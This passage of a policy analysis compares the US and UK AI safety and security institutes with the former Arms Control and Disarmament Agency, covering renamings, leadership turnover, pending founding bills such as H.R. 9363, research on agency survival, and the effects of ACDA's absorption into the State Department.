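The institute's research partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, is an example of this continuity. It was announced in February 2025, the month Kelly left, and continued while the institute changed its name twice and its leader several times. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the partnership's first product, DualChem, appeared on 28 October 2026. DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions that measures how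 much a model helps users with procedures that could serve either good or harmful ends. Scale's head of policy said that the government had chosen chemistry as the subject. The project shows that a technical agreement can survive considerable political disturbance at higher levels, though one project cannot show that all the institute's work continued at the same pace.

The US institute's survival depends heavily on the Commerce Secretary, who could close it in a day, whereas abolishing ACDA took about four years. Members of Congress have proposed bills to give the institute a firmer basis.

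### CAISI and the AI Action Plan

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing AI systems. The body stayed in NIST, kept its voluntary agreements, and continued to test whether AI systems could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick needed only a press statement to make the change, whereas a president would have needed Congress to rename ACDA because the agency's name was in the 1961 act.

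Trump's order of January 2025 had given his advisers 180 days to write a plan for AI. *America's AI Action Plan* came out on 23 July, and it gave CAISI a substantial list of tasks:

- to evaluate the most advanced American models for risks to national security, working with their developers
- to assess rival countries' AI systems for security flaws and foreign influence
- to study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points or censor their answers
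- to help other federal agencies run their own evaluations
- to bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare methods
- to help write security standards for data centres

The plan also named CAISI among the bodies that should recruit leading AI researchers. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

The review that might have closed the institute instead gave it a new purpose. The plan's recommendations had no legal force, so the plan protects the institute only as long as the administration remains interested in it. Even so, it changed the institute's position inside the government. CAISI's predecessor had been a leftover from Biden's presidency in February 2025, but by August officials could defend the institute's work by citing a document that Trump had endorsed.

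### Three heads in four months

CAISI lost two directors between April and July 2026. Collin Burns started in April, and the White House pushed him out four days later. *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing The Hill, attributes his removal to his ties to Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July, which a Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed without giving a reason. The Hill reported that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. If so, the administration had three months to find a permanent successor but did not have one ready when he left.

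Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head while continuing to run NIST. He still held both jobs in early November, when ABC News reported that the institute had no permanent leader. The arrangement keeps the post filled, and Raman has more standing in the department than a unit head would. But he can give the institute only part of his attention, because NIST has thousands of staff and its work ranges from atomic clocks to fire research.

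Nobody in the White House was clearly in charge of AI policy that summer either. David Sacks, who had led it, stepped down in March, and the president had not replaced him by the time Fall resigned. PYMNTS, citing CNBC, notes that the White House did not list CAISI among the agencies involved when it announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities. Testing models' ability to find such vulnerabilities is one of CAISI's main tasks. The omission is weak evidence of lost influence, but it resembles an early stage of ACDA's decline, when other departments began running the interagency groups.

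Unlike ACDA's senior officials, the head of the US institute does not need Senate confirmation. This let the administration install Fall within weeks of dismissing Burns, but it has not prevented a long vacancy since July. Exempting a director from confirmation removes one cause of vacancies, but an administration can still be slow to choose someone. The exemption also makes a director politically easier to dismiss. A president who removes someone the Senate has just confirmed offends the senators who voted for the nominee, but no senators had voted for Burns.

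Burns's dismissal also exposed a problem that ACDA rarely faced. Most people with experience of the largest AI models have worked for one of a few companies, and an administration that falls out with one of those companies may come to distrust anyone who has worked there. Nixon's purge of ACDA in 1973 grew out of a similar suspicion of divided loyalty, but those people were suspected because they supported a policy, not because they had worked for a particular firm.

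### The third American name

At the end of September 2026, Trump said he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence" (IANS, *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’*, 2026). By the afternoon of 30 September, NIST had retitled its general web page on AI, which dates from 2017, *Super intelligence*. CAISI had become CAISSI by late October. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the wider federal government also adopted the term, although some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate.

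The first renaming of the US institute was more significant than the second. Lutnick made that decision about the institute itself and explained it by criticizing what the institute had stood for. The second followed from a change of vocabulary across the whole government, so it is almost no evidence of what anyone thinks of the institute. More importantly, by November 2026 the institute had stopped publishing its research, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office.

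### From British taskforce to institute

In April 2023 the British government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became its institute. The taskforce was named after the large general-purpose models on which developers build many different products. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair on 12 June and answered to both the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology minister. In September the body was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. Sunak announced in late October that Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute, and the taskforce became the institute at the Bletchley summit the following week. Nate Burnikell, the taskforce's head of safety, moved to the institute, according to the official biography *Nate Burnikell*, and is now one of its leaders.

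Under the founding paper of November 2023, the institute took over the taskforce's research and evaluation. The taskforce's work on finding uses for AI in public services and building up British AI capacity stayed with policy officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. This separated the people who tested AI from those who promoted it, although both still belonged to the same department.

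The taskforce gave the British institute a head start. On 5 February 2024, Hogarth reported in *AI Safety Institute* (2024) that the institute had 23 technical researchers and planned to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. He also announced two research directors: Geoffrey Irving, who had led work at Google DeepMind on keeping very capable systems under human supervision, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist who took charge of research on AI's effects on society. Raimondo named the American institute's first director two days later.

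Hogarth, the chair, shared the leadership with Oliver Ilott, a civil servant who was the founding director. As an outsider, Hogarth could recruit from companies and universities, and Ilott knew how to get things done in a British ministry. The institute was part of the science and technology department, which Sunak had created only in February 2023.

### From safety to security

The Labour government elected in July 2024 kept the institute that its Conservative predecessor had founded. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute. This was three days after Vance's speech in Paris and almost four months before Lutnick removed "safety" from the American institute's name. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's record of his appointments, dates the new name from 10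 February.

Hogarth remained chair after the renaming, and Ilott remained director until later in the year. The same official record shows that Hogarth's first appointment as chair ran for eighteen months, to December 2024, and his next for a year. Such short terms let ministers who dislike a chair's advice wait for the appointment to expire instead of dismissing the chair. They evidently did not do this with Hogarth, because the AI Security Institute's website still listed him as chair in mid-2026, six months after the recorded end date.

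Ilott was promoted to interim director general for AI in the parent department, which put him in charge of the officials responsible for AI policy. Adam Beaumont replaced him as interim director, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported. Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and had run an AI research laboratory there. His background suited an institute that had just put "security" in its name, but this doesn't prove that the name drove the choice, because the same background would also have made him a strong candidate for the AI Safety Institute.

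Beaumont was still interim director in mid-2026, so the British institute also went for many months without a permanent head. But he was in a much stronger position than the American acting director, who had another agency to run, because he had experienced colleagues and one of them advised the prime minister. Hogarth, Irving and Summerfield had all been there since the institute's first months. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led an AI governance team at OpenAI before helping to set up the institute. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI, while keeping her post at the institute.

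### The end of the parent department

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology within days. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for the institute, AI strategy and the use of AI in public services moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of the government. Burnham also set up an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, with a new AI Taskforce inside it to direct the government's overall policy. This taskforce shares its name and some of its people with the 2023 taskforce but is otherwise unconnected to it.

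It is slightly unclear which part of government the institute belongs to. Ruth Anderson, a government minister, told the House of Lords that it would belong to the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. This is consistent with the Cabinet Office's announcement, because the new office contains the Cabinet Office's core functions. At the end of November, the institute's website still described it as part of the abolished science department. The most likely explanation is that the page was out of date, since the Cabinet Office had announced the institute's new vice-chair in September.

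Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the Lords, warned in the same debate that any body going through such a reorganisation needs twelve months to settle, and that developers produce about three generations of their most advanced models in that time. He asked for assurances that the institute would keep its momentum. Anderson replied that AI now had a dedicated minister, Kanishka Narayan, who would attend Cabinet. His reply addressed political attention more than whether the testers would lose a year to new managers and paperwork.

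The institute's public record shows that it has remained active since then. In August Henry de Zoete became director and Burnikell became chief strategy officer. De Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and longtime government adviser, had played a key role in founding the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Also in August, the government put Ilott in charge of the new AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Leung gave up her two full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons. She stayed on as the institute's vice-chair and as security adviser to the AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

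Britain's institute has had three directors in three years, about the turnover of a troubled agency. But people who leave a post there have tended to stay close to the institute, and the new director knew it from the beginning. This arrangement is weak because it depends on a small circle of people who know one another, and a prime minister with no interest in AI could disperse them without changing any rules.

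### The British institute at the end of 2026

The institute ended the year with more political attention than at any time since the Bletchley summit. On 29 November, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They called the outlook highly uncertain, but wrote that on the current course AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee ...".

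Burnham read parts of the letter aloud the next day to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, and published it that afternoon. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) gives a transcript. Burnham credited Sunak, a Conservative, with establishing the institute. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the next meeting of the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027 (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

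The letter shows that the institute's directors can put a serious warning in front of the prime minister and that he may make it public. By law, ACDA's directors could also take warnings to the president, but in practice they often could not. But Burnham wanted this warning. He had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda, and the letter supported a policy he was about to announce. A harder test would be a letter that embarrassed him, such as one about a model his own departments had started to use.

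The institute's standing abroad is less secure. In September the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from it until US agencies finished their own reviews, and access returned after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) conclude in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute can no longer take early access for granted, because it has no legal power to demand it.

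### ACDA and the institutes compared

The names of these bodies are a poor guide to how well they are doing. Both institutes have dropped "safety" from their names but continued to test models, and ACDA kept its name throughout its decline.

Age is a better guide, and it is a reason for caution about both institutes. In 1964, when ACDA was three years old, it still had its first director and a growing budget, and its decline began only when it was eight. The US institute has already been through a change of purpose, the dismissal of a director and a long vacancy. The British institute has had a smoother start, but all three prime ministers in that time have found it useful.

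| | ACDA | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding instrument | Act of Congress, September 1961 | Commerce Department decision, November 2023 | Government decision, November 2023, building on a taskforce |
| Parent | None; an independent agency until the State Department absorbed it | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Science and technology department until July 2026, then the Cabinet Office |
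| Appointment of the head | President nominates, Senate confirms | Administration appoints, with no Senate vote | Government appoints the director and the chair, with no vote in Parliament |
| Age | 37 years at abolition in 1999 | 3 years in December 2026 | 3 years in December 2026, or 3½ counting the taskforce |
| Number of renamings | None | Two (2025 and 2026) | One (2025), or three counting the taskforce's names |

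## Choosing the legal basis: executive decision or statute

A founding law matters, even though the US institute has survived without one and ACDA declined despite having one, because the legal basis determines who has to agree before a government can close a body, rename it or cut off its money. A founding law makes closing a body much harder than underfunding it.

### Who has to agree

The Commerce Secretary could close the US institute with a single decision. NIST would reassign or dismiss the staff under ordinary civil service rules, and the agreements with developers would lapse or pass to another NIST office. The department's annual spending law usually requires it to give the appropriations committees in Congress 15 days' notice before it eliminates a programme or renames an office. This gives sympathetic members time to object but no power to block the change.

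A body with a statutory basis is harder to close. Both houses have to get a bill through committee and pass the same text. In the Senate, 41 of the 100 members can usually block a bill by refusing to end debate. If the president vetoes it, overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses. A committee chair or a determined minority can therefore keep a body open even when most legislators would be willing to close it.

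Likewise, only Congress can change an agency's name once it is written into law, but an administration can still change the name people use. In September 2025 Trump authorized the Defense Department to call itself the "Department of War" as a secondary title, without changing its legal name.

A statutory body is safe from abolition while Congress does nothing, but it can still run out of money, because Congress has to keep passing appropriations. The few members who write the spending bills can also remove a small agency's budget with one line in a long bill that everyone else needs to pass. Officials can weaken a body without Congress too, by leaving posts empty or reassigning its staff. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 generally obliges a president to spend what Congress has appropriated, but legal challenges take months, and a team of a few dozen specialists may have found other jobs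 by then.

In Britain a minister can close a unit of a department, but closing a statutory body normally takes an act of Parliament. A British government usually has a majority in the House of Commons and controls its timetable, so needing an act is more likely to delay a closure and force a public debate than to prevent it. The government can also start winding a body down before the law changes. In March 2025 it announced that it would abolish NHS England, the statutory body that runs the health service, and began planning to halve the body's workforce long before Parliament could repeal the relevant law.

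### What the 1961 act did for ACDA

ACDA's statute gave it time and some bargaining power. The agency closed more than four years after the State Department proposed absorbing it, and in 1997 its director could still negotiate terms.

The statute did much less to protect the agency's work, since Nixon could make his 1973 cuts without changing the law. The requirement that the Senate confirm assistant directors even helped ACDA's opponents, because it let Helms hold up nominations.

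### How long American agencies last

Political scientists have studied agency survival since the 1970s, and their early results suggested that public bodies rarely close. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman traced 175 federal organizations that existed in 1923 and found that 148 of them, or 85 percent, still existed in 1973. He put the death rate at about 28 per 10,000 organizations a year, roughly half the failure rate of American businesses.

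Kaufman's method missed bodies that the government created after 1923 and closed before 1973. It also started with organizations that had already survived until 1923. Both features make agencies look more durable than they are, and the missing short-lived bodies are the most relevant to someone founding a new institute.

David Lewis corrected for this in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002). He used the government's annual manual to track agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 62 percent of them had ended by the close of that period. He then used survival analysis, which estimates the chance that an agency that has lasted to a given age will end soon, and how that chance changes with circumstances. Agencies were more likely to end when people hostile to them came to power.

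An agency's risk of termination also depends on its age. In *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), Daniel Carpenter and Lewis argued that politicians learn about an agency mostly from its occasional failures. Since politicians have little evidence at first, they tend to wait before closing it. The risk of termination should therefore start low, rise, and fall again once the agency has proved itself. Carpenter and Lewis's data on American agencies fit this pattern, and they also found that pressure on the federal budget affected survival. If the pattern holds for AI safety institutes, an institute's surviving its first three years is weak evidence that it will survive the next five.

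In *Agencies by Presidential Design* (2002), William Howell and David Lewis compared agencies created by Congress with those created by presidents or their officials, using 425 agencies founded between 1946 and 1995. Those created by executive action had significantly less insulation from presidential control, such as a fixed term for the head or a place outside the president's direct chain of command. In later work, Lewis found that insulated agencies lasted longer. Together these results suggest that agencies created by statute tend to outlive those created by executive action, but they do not show how many years a statute adds.

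The raw difference in lifespan between agencies created by statute and those created by executive decision probably exaggerates what a statute does, because agencies do not receive statutes at random. A founding law needs a coalition large enough to pass it, and the same coalition may protect the agency's budget for years afterwards, so the agency might have lasted just as long without the law. Presidents also create some bodies by order because the job is temporary, and closing early is no sign of weakness in those bodies. Statistical controls for party and budget deficits help, but they can't fully measure how much legislators care about a particular agency.

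All of these counts also depend on what a researcher treats as the end of an agency. ACDA clearly ended in 1999, although most of its staff continued similar work at the State Department. The US institute might count as one body or three.

### A statute without money: the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by law in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. Twelve members of Congress, six from each house and divided equally between the parties, governed the office. By the 1990s it had a budget of about $22 million and about 140 permanent staff. It produced some 750 studies in its lifetime. OTA is the closest American precedent for an expert body that informs politicians about technology and has no power over anyone.

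After winning both houses in 1994, Republicans wanted to show that Congress would cut its own spending. Critics said that OTA's reports took too long and duplicated work available elsewhere. Some also remembered OTA's doubts about Reagan's missile defence programme. Congress declined to fund the office for fiscal year 1996, and it closed at the end of September 1995.

Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), so the agency still exists in law, though it has no funding or staff. Congress could revive it with only an appropriation. The House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final spending law left the money out. Graham valued ACDA's legal survival because a determined director could rebuild a weakened agency. OTA's record suggests that this works only while some staff remain. After its specialists left,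 the law gave supporters little more than a convenient starting point for reviving it.

### A statute the executive did not wait for: USAID

President Kennedy created the US Agency for International Development (USAID) by executive action in 1961. Congress gave it a statutory basis in 1998, in the same legislation that abolished ACDA. Kaufman's evidence suggests that USAID should have been fairly safe, since it was more than sixty years old and had over 10,000 staff.

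On 20 January 2025 Trump froze foreign aid for 90 days. Within about two weeks officials had closed USAID's headquarters to its staff, begun placing most of them on leave, and made Secretary of State Marco Rubio the acting head. In March Rubio announced the cancellation of 83 percent of its programmes. On 1 July the State Department took over what was left, although Congress had not voted to abolish the agency.

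A federal judge ruled in March that the dismantling probably violated the Constitution, but an appeals court suspended the ruling ten days later. In July Congress cancelled about $8 billion in foreign aid that it had already approved. The majority in Congress had evidently decided not to defend an agency that Congress had put into law.

USAID is a more worrying precedent than OTA. Congress closed OTA through its ordinary power over spending, but the executive began closing USAID before Congress had acted, and neither the courts nor Congress stopped it in time. A statute still gives employees and contractors grounds to sue, and a different Congress might have resisted. But a statute protects an agency only if someone enforces it quickly, and an AI institute with a few dozen technical staff could lose its capacity much faster than USAID did.

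### H.R. 9363, clause by clause

Congress has been considering a founding law for the US institute for more than two years. A House committee approved one such bill in September 2024, two days after its introduction, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket (2024), but it went no further. The bill's official title called for evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a successor, H.R. 9363, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House, 2026). Its official title is nearly identical but omits that phrase.

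The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version that went before the committee, says the Commerce Secretary "shall" establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation in NIST within 60 days of the bill becoming law. This requirement is the main gain over the present arrangement, because a secretary who closed the center would be breaking the law. Unlike the 1961 act, the bill has no clause transferring an existing body's staff, records and money to the new one. The secretary would presumably turn the current institute into the center, but the bill does not require this.

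Under the bill, the secretary would appoint the director within three months, without a Senate vote. The bill requires the director to have suitable experience but sets no fixed term and no limits on dismissal, so it would not have protected Burns, whom the White House removed after four days. The three-month deadline covers only the first appointment, so it would not prevent a later vacancy like the current one.

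The bill lists the director's duties under seven headings, including testing models for risks to national and economic security under voluntary agreements, assessing systems from hostile countries, and helping NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards. The last heading allows any other action the director considers necessary for the center's broader activities. The bill also leaves the center to define, in coordination with other agencies, which AI systems it covers and to update the definition as technology changes. This is sensible because a definition written by Congress in 2026 could be out of date by the time the center is staffed.

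Two clauses would help the director give advice. One would require the White House to include the director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy, and the other would let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. ACDA had similar rights and often gained little from them, but the clauses would still improve on the current position, where the head of the institute has no legal right to take part.

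The disclosure clause is more restrictive. The center could not publish information a company provided unless the company consented, and no government body could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. Some protection is necessary because companies will share more if they know their secrets are safe. But the director may publish an evaluation only as "appropriate", and the bill does not say whether a finding drawn from confidential access counts as the company's information. A developer could argue that it does and refuse to let the center publish an embarrassing result. Congress could fix this by protecting trade secrets and technical details while stating that the center's conclusions belong to the center.

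The bill would let the secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil service rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. Any other employees would be hired on ordinary terms. The secretary would write an annual report to Congress on the center's budget, goals, staffing gaps and the AI capabilities it expects to matter for national security. As a political appointee, the secretary could soften an unwelcome assessment before legislators see it.

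The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, and the whole section would expire five years after enactment. The secretary could perhaps then keep the center going by executive decision, as now, but opponents could cite the expiry as Congress's decision that the work was finished.

### The larger House draft and the Senate bill

Earlier in June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a much more ambitious discussion draft, the U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It would authorize $100 million a year for the institute and let it charge fees to large developers and to the auditors it licensed. The institute could spend the fees without waiting for an appropriation, so it would still have some funding if Congress did not act.

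The money would pay for the institute to help enforce rules on large developers, a role it has never had. Developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents to the institute within 15 days. The institute would license outside auditors to check whether developers followed their plans and whether the plans were adequate. It would read the auditors' reports and refer possible violations to the Attorney General, and the Justice Department would bring the cases.

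A body with these tasks would be harder to abandon, because developers would need its licensed auditors to comply with the law. It would also face more opposition. The draft would also override many state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. One safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

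The draft's section on the institute would expire after three years, along with the power to charge fees. Setting up the licensing system could easily take the first year, leaving auditors and developers only a short time to get used to it before Congress had to renew it.

The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3952, which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in February, would instead write the center into NIST's founding law with no end date. But it authorizes no specific sum for the center and has no provision on who would head it. The center's stated mission is to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices, which is narrower than testing models for the government.

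| | H.R. 9363 (committee substitute) | Great American AI Act draft | S. 3952 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Center for AI Security and Innovation | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation |
| Head | Director chosen by the Commerce Secretary | Director chosen by the Commerce Secretary | Not specified; the center sits under NIST's director |
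| Listed duties | 7 | 27 | 17 |
| Authorized money | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029, plus fees | No sum for the center |
| Role in enforcement | None | Licenses auditors and refers cases | None |
| End date | 5 years after enactment | 3 years after enactment | None |

In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed something far stronger, a cabinet-level agency to enforce a ban on superintelligence (Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes a pause on advanced AI development until the agency is running and has set its rules. The agency would be a regulator, not an AI safety institute, but while the pause lasted, developers would have a strong reason to want Congress to fund and staff it.

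### How far the bills and the money have got

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 by 29 votes to 0. Members added work on standards for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), explaining how models reach their outputs, and AI systems that do AI research. Obernolte offered amendments to raise the authorization to $100 million a year and to lift the limit on expert hires, then withdrew both. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, he called $20 million "insufficient" but acknowledged that nobody yet knew the right amount. Committee chair Brian Babin supported a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill.

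A unanimous committee vote is a good sign of bipartisan support, but it doesn't get a bill onto the floor. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the full House by 17 September. Obernolte and Trahan had meanwhile turned the part of their draft on audits and incident reports into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The latest action on that bill listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) is its referral to two committees on 23 July.

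Congress has little time to pass a statute, because unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The most likely shortcut is to attach the institute to the annual defence authorization bill, which would avoid a separate floor fight. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe it as one of the few bills that Congress must pass every year, and count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 version. Opponents could use a similar shortcut to abolish an institute, as Congress did when it ended ACDA through a huge spending bill.

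Congress has handled the institute's funding separately from these bills. For fiscal 2026 it set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million for the institute, according to the explanatory statement quoted by Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service. Under this wording, NIST had to spend at least $55 million on AI research but could have spent nothing on the institute.

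The administration's 2027 budget plans for NIST would raise the institute's funding from $11 million to $28 million, while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $844 million to $729 million. The House bill would provide $725 million for those programmes, according to a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats. H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million for the institute, but this would not be a legal minimum, and it is too far below the request to serve as a practical one. The bill's value is that it would require the center to stay open.

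### What British governments have promised

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's planned laws, said only that ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that a law the following year would make developers' voluntary commitments binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, with more independence from ministers.

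That bill did not appear in 2025. Press reports attributed the delay partly to the government's wish to stay close to the Trump administration, and ministers began to talk of a broader bill that would also cover copyright. The institute's move to the Cabinet Office in 2026 needed no vote in Parliament. The move would have been less disruptive if the institute had been a separate legal entity with its own accounts and contracts.

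In 2023 Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill to create an AI Authority. He reintroduced it in 2025, but such bills seldom become law without government support.

The British institute has grown and kept its staff while ministers postponed the law. So far, the main drawback of having no statute is that the institute still cannot demand access to models. The drawbacks could be greater under a prime minister who wanted to close the institute, since the safeguards Kyle described have only been promised.

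### The case for staying without a statute

The best argument for creating an institute by executive decision is speed. The US institute was testing unreleased models within about a year of its announcement, while Congress has still not passed a statute to establish it.

An institute created by executive decision can also change direction quickly. The institutes were set up around concerns from 2023, and AI has changed a great deal since then. A list of duties in a bill can soon need revision. Members found three gaps in H.R. 9363 the first time the committee considered it, and added to the list. The Great American AI Act draft has the opposite problem of too many duties. Its 27 duties include drawing up a list of occupations for AI training and studying how AI could help the government combat fraud, and a future director could keep all the staff busy on these while still claiming to obey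 the law.

The draft also defines the models it covers by a training-computation threshold of 10^26 operations. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computation, those models will fall outside the definition. A secretary could correct a mistake like this in a day, while Congress might take years.

Asking for a law also gives opponents and affected companies a chance to shape the institute. H.R. 9363 would impose a consent rule for disclosure, a limit on expert hires and an expiry date, none of which the institute needs to operate today. The expiry date is especially awkward because the institute's legal authority would end unless Congress acted again, perhaps when few members were interested in AI risk. Currently, the institute can continue until someone decides to close it.

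These arguments are strong for an institute's first year or two and weaken after that. Speed matters less once the staff are in place. Rigidity mostly comes from poor drafting. ACDA's four broad functions remained usable for nearly four decades, and H.R. 9363 shows that a bill can leave technical definitions to the people who understand them. The restrictions are a real drawback, and supporters should be willing to drop a bill if they become too severe.

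An established institute should seek a statute while concern is high enough to pass one. The best American version would combine the permanence of S. 3952 with the short list of duties and the access to the National Security Council in H.R. 9363, and add a clause like the one in the 1961 act that transfers the existing staff and records. If Congress insists on a regular review, it can put the time limit on the center's funding authorization rather than on the center itself.

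## Choosing its place in government: independent body or part of a department

A founding law also has to say where the new body will sit. An independent agency can disagree with any department but may have no allies when it does, while a unit within a department can draw on the department's influence but its head works for someone with other aims. Most of ACDA's staff experienced both arrangements, because they went on doing similar work in the State Department after it absorbed the agency in April 1999. The history of that work over the next quarter of a century is the best available evidence of how absorption affects an expert body.

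### The safeguards in the merger

By early 1997 ACDA's leaders expected to lose the agency, so they tried to preserve its independent advice inside the State Department. According to Graham, they took their opening position from the Senate's rejected bill of 1961, which would have put an independent arms control agency within State. They won most of what they asked for:

- An under secretary of state would take over ACDA's work, with the additional title of senior adviser to the president.
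- The under secretary could write to the president. The memorandum would pass through the Secretary of State, who had to forward it but could attach a comment.
- The under secretary would attend every NSC meeting on arms control and could dissent there from the Secretary of State. That dissent alone would be enough to send an issue to the president.
- Arms control and nonproliferation would each have a bureau, meaning a division of the department with its own assistant secretary.
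- The staff who judged whether other countries were keeping their treaties would have a separate office. Under pressure from Congress, this later became a third bureau.
- State would chair the government's working groups on nonproliferation. The NSC staff would still chair the group on arms control, but State could call its meetings.
- ACDA's technical experts would keep their jobs and their chances of promotion.

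On paper, chairing interagency groups gave the State Department's arms control officials more influence than ACDA had in the 1970s, when it led none of the main groups.

Direct access to the president was the last point to be agreed, because no State Department official except the secretary had it. Holum, in *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again*, describes making his case to Albright in the car on the way to an NSC meeting, where the two took opposite sides. On the way back, Albright said that this had worked well and that they should go ahead.

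ACDA wanted the terms in writing so that they would outlast the Clinton administration. A June 1998 presidential directive recorded the under secretary's seat at the NSC and State's role in the working groups. The department's official reorganization plan included a promise that independent views on arms control would reach the president, and Graham says that changing the plan was supposed to require a new law. But a president can replace a predecessor's directive at will, and nobody outside the government had a practical way to enforce the plan.

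### What changed in 2001

The people who designed the new structure ran it for only 20 months. Norman Wulf, who had moved from ACDA to the State Department, told senators in 2008 that the separate voice worked "sort of" well in that time (U.S. Senate, *National Security Bureaucracy for Arms Control, Counterproliferation, and Nonproliferation*, 2009).

In February 2001 President George W. Bush's first national security directive abolished the old working groups and let his national security adviser choose the chairs of their successors on arms control and proliferation. Bush's under secretary, John Bolton, had strong doubts about the value of treaties and international institutions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reorganization Run Amok*. Holum writes that Bolton relied on officials who shared his enthusiasm for tougher enforcement against the spread of weapons and let the other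 offices languish.

Graham told the senators that, as far as he knew, no under secretary in the Bush years had used the right to appeal to the president. Bolton may not have needed it. Andrew Semmel, a political appointee who had worked on nonproliferation at State, said at the same hearing that Bolton was reported to have close ties to the vice president's office. ACDA's negotiators had secured access to the White House for whoever held the post, but they could not ensure that the holder would want to use it to pass on the experts' advice.

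### The inspector general's report

In 2004, five years after the merger, the State Department's Office of Inspector General began examining the three bureaus. Its report *The Bureau of Arms Control* (2004) described a skilled staff with a "withering" mission. State had staffed its nuclear treaty office to negotiate a third Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) with Russia, but the negotiation never happened and the office shrank by half. A small group of senior officials had negotiated the only new nuclear treaty since the merger, the three-page Moscow Treaty of 2002.

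The bureau therefore looked for other work. After the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, the office that had handled it turned to missile defence, which the treaty had restricted. The assistant secretary spent much of his time persuading Latin American and Caribbean governments not to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court. The staff had not chosen this mission drift. Their original work had run out, partly because the Cold War was over and partly because the administration did not want more treaties.

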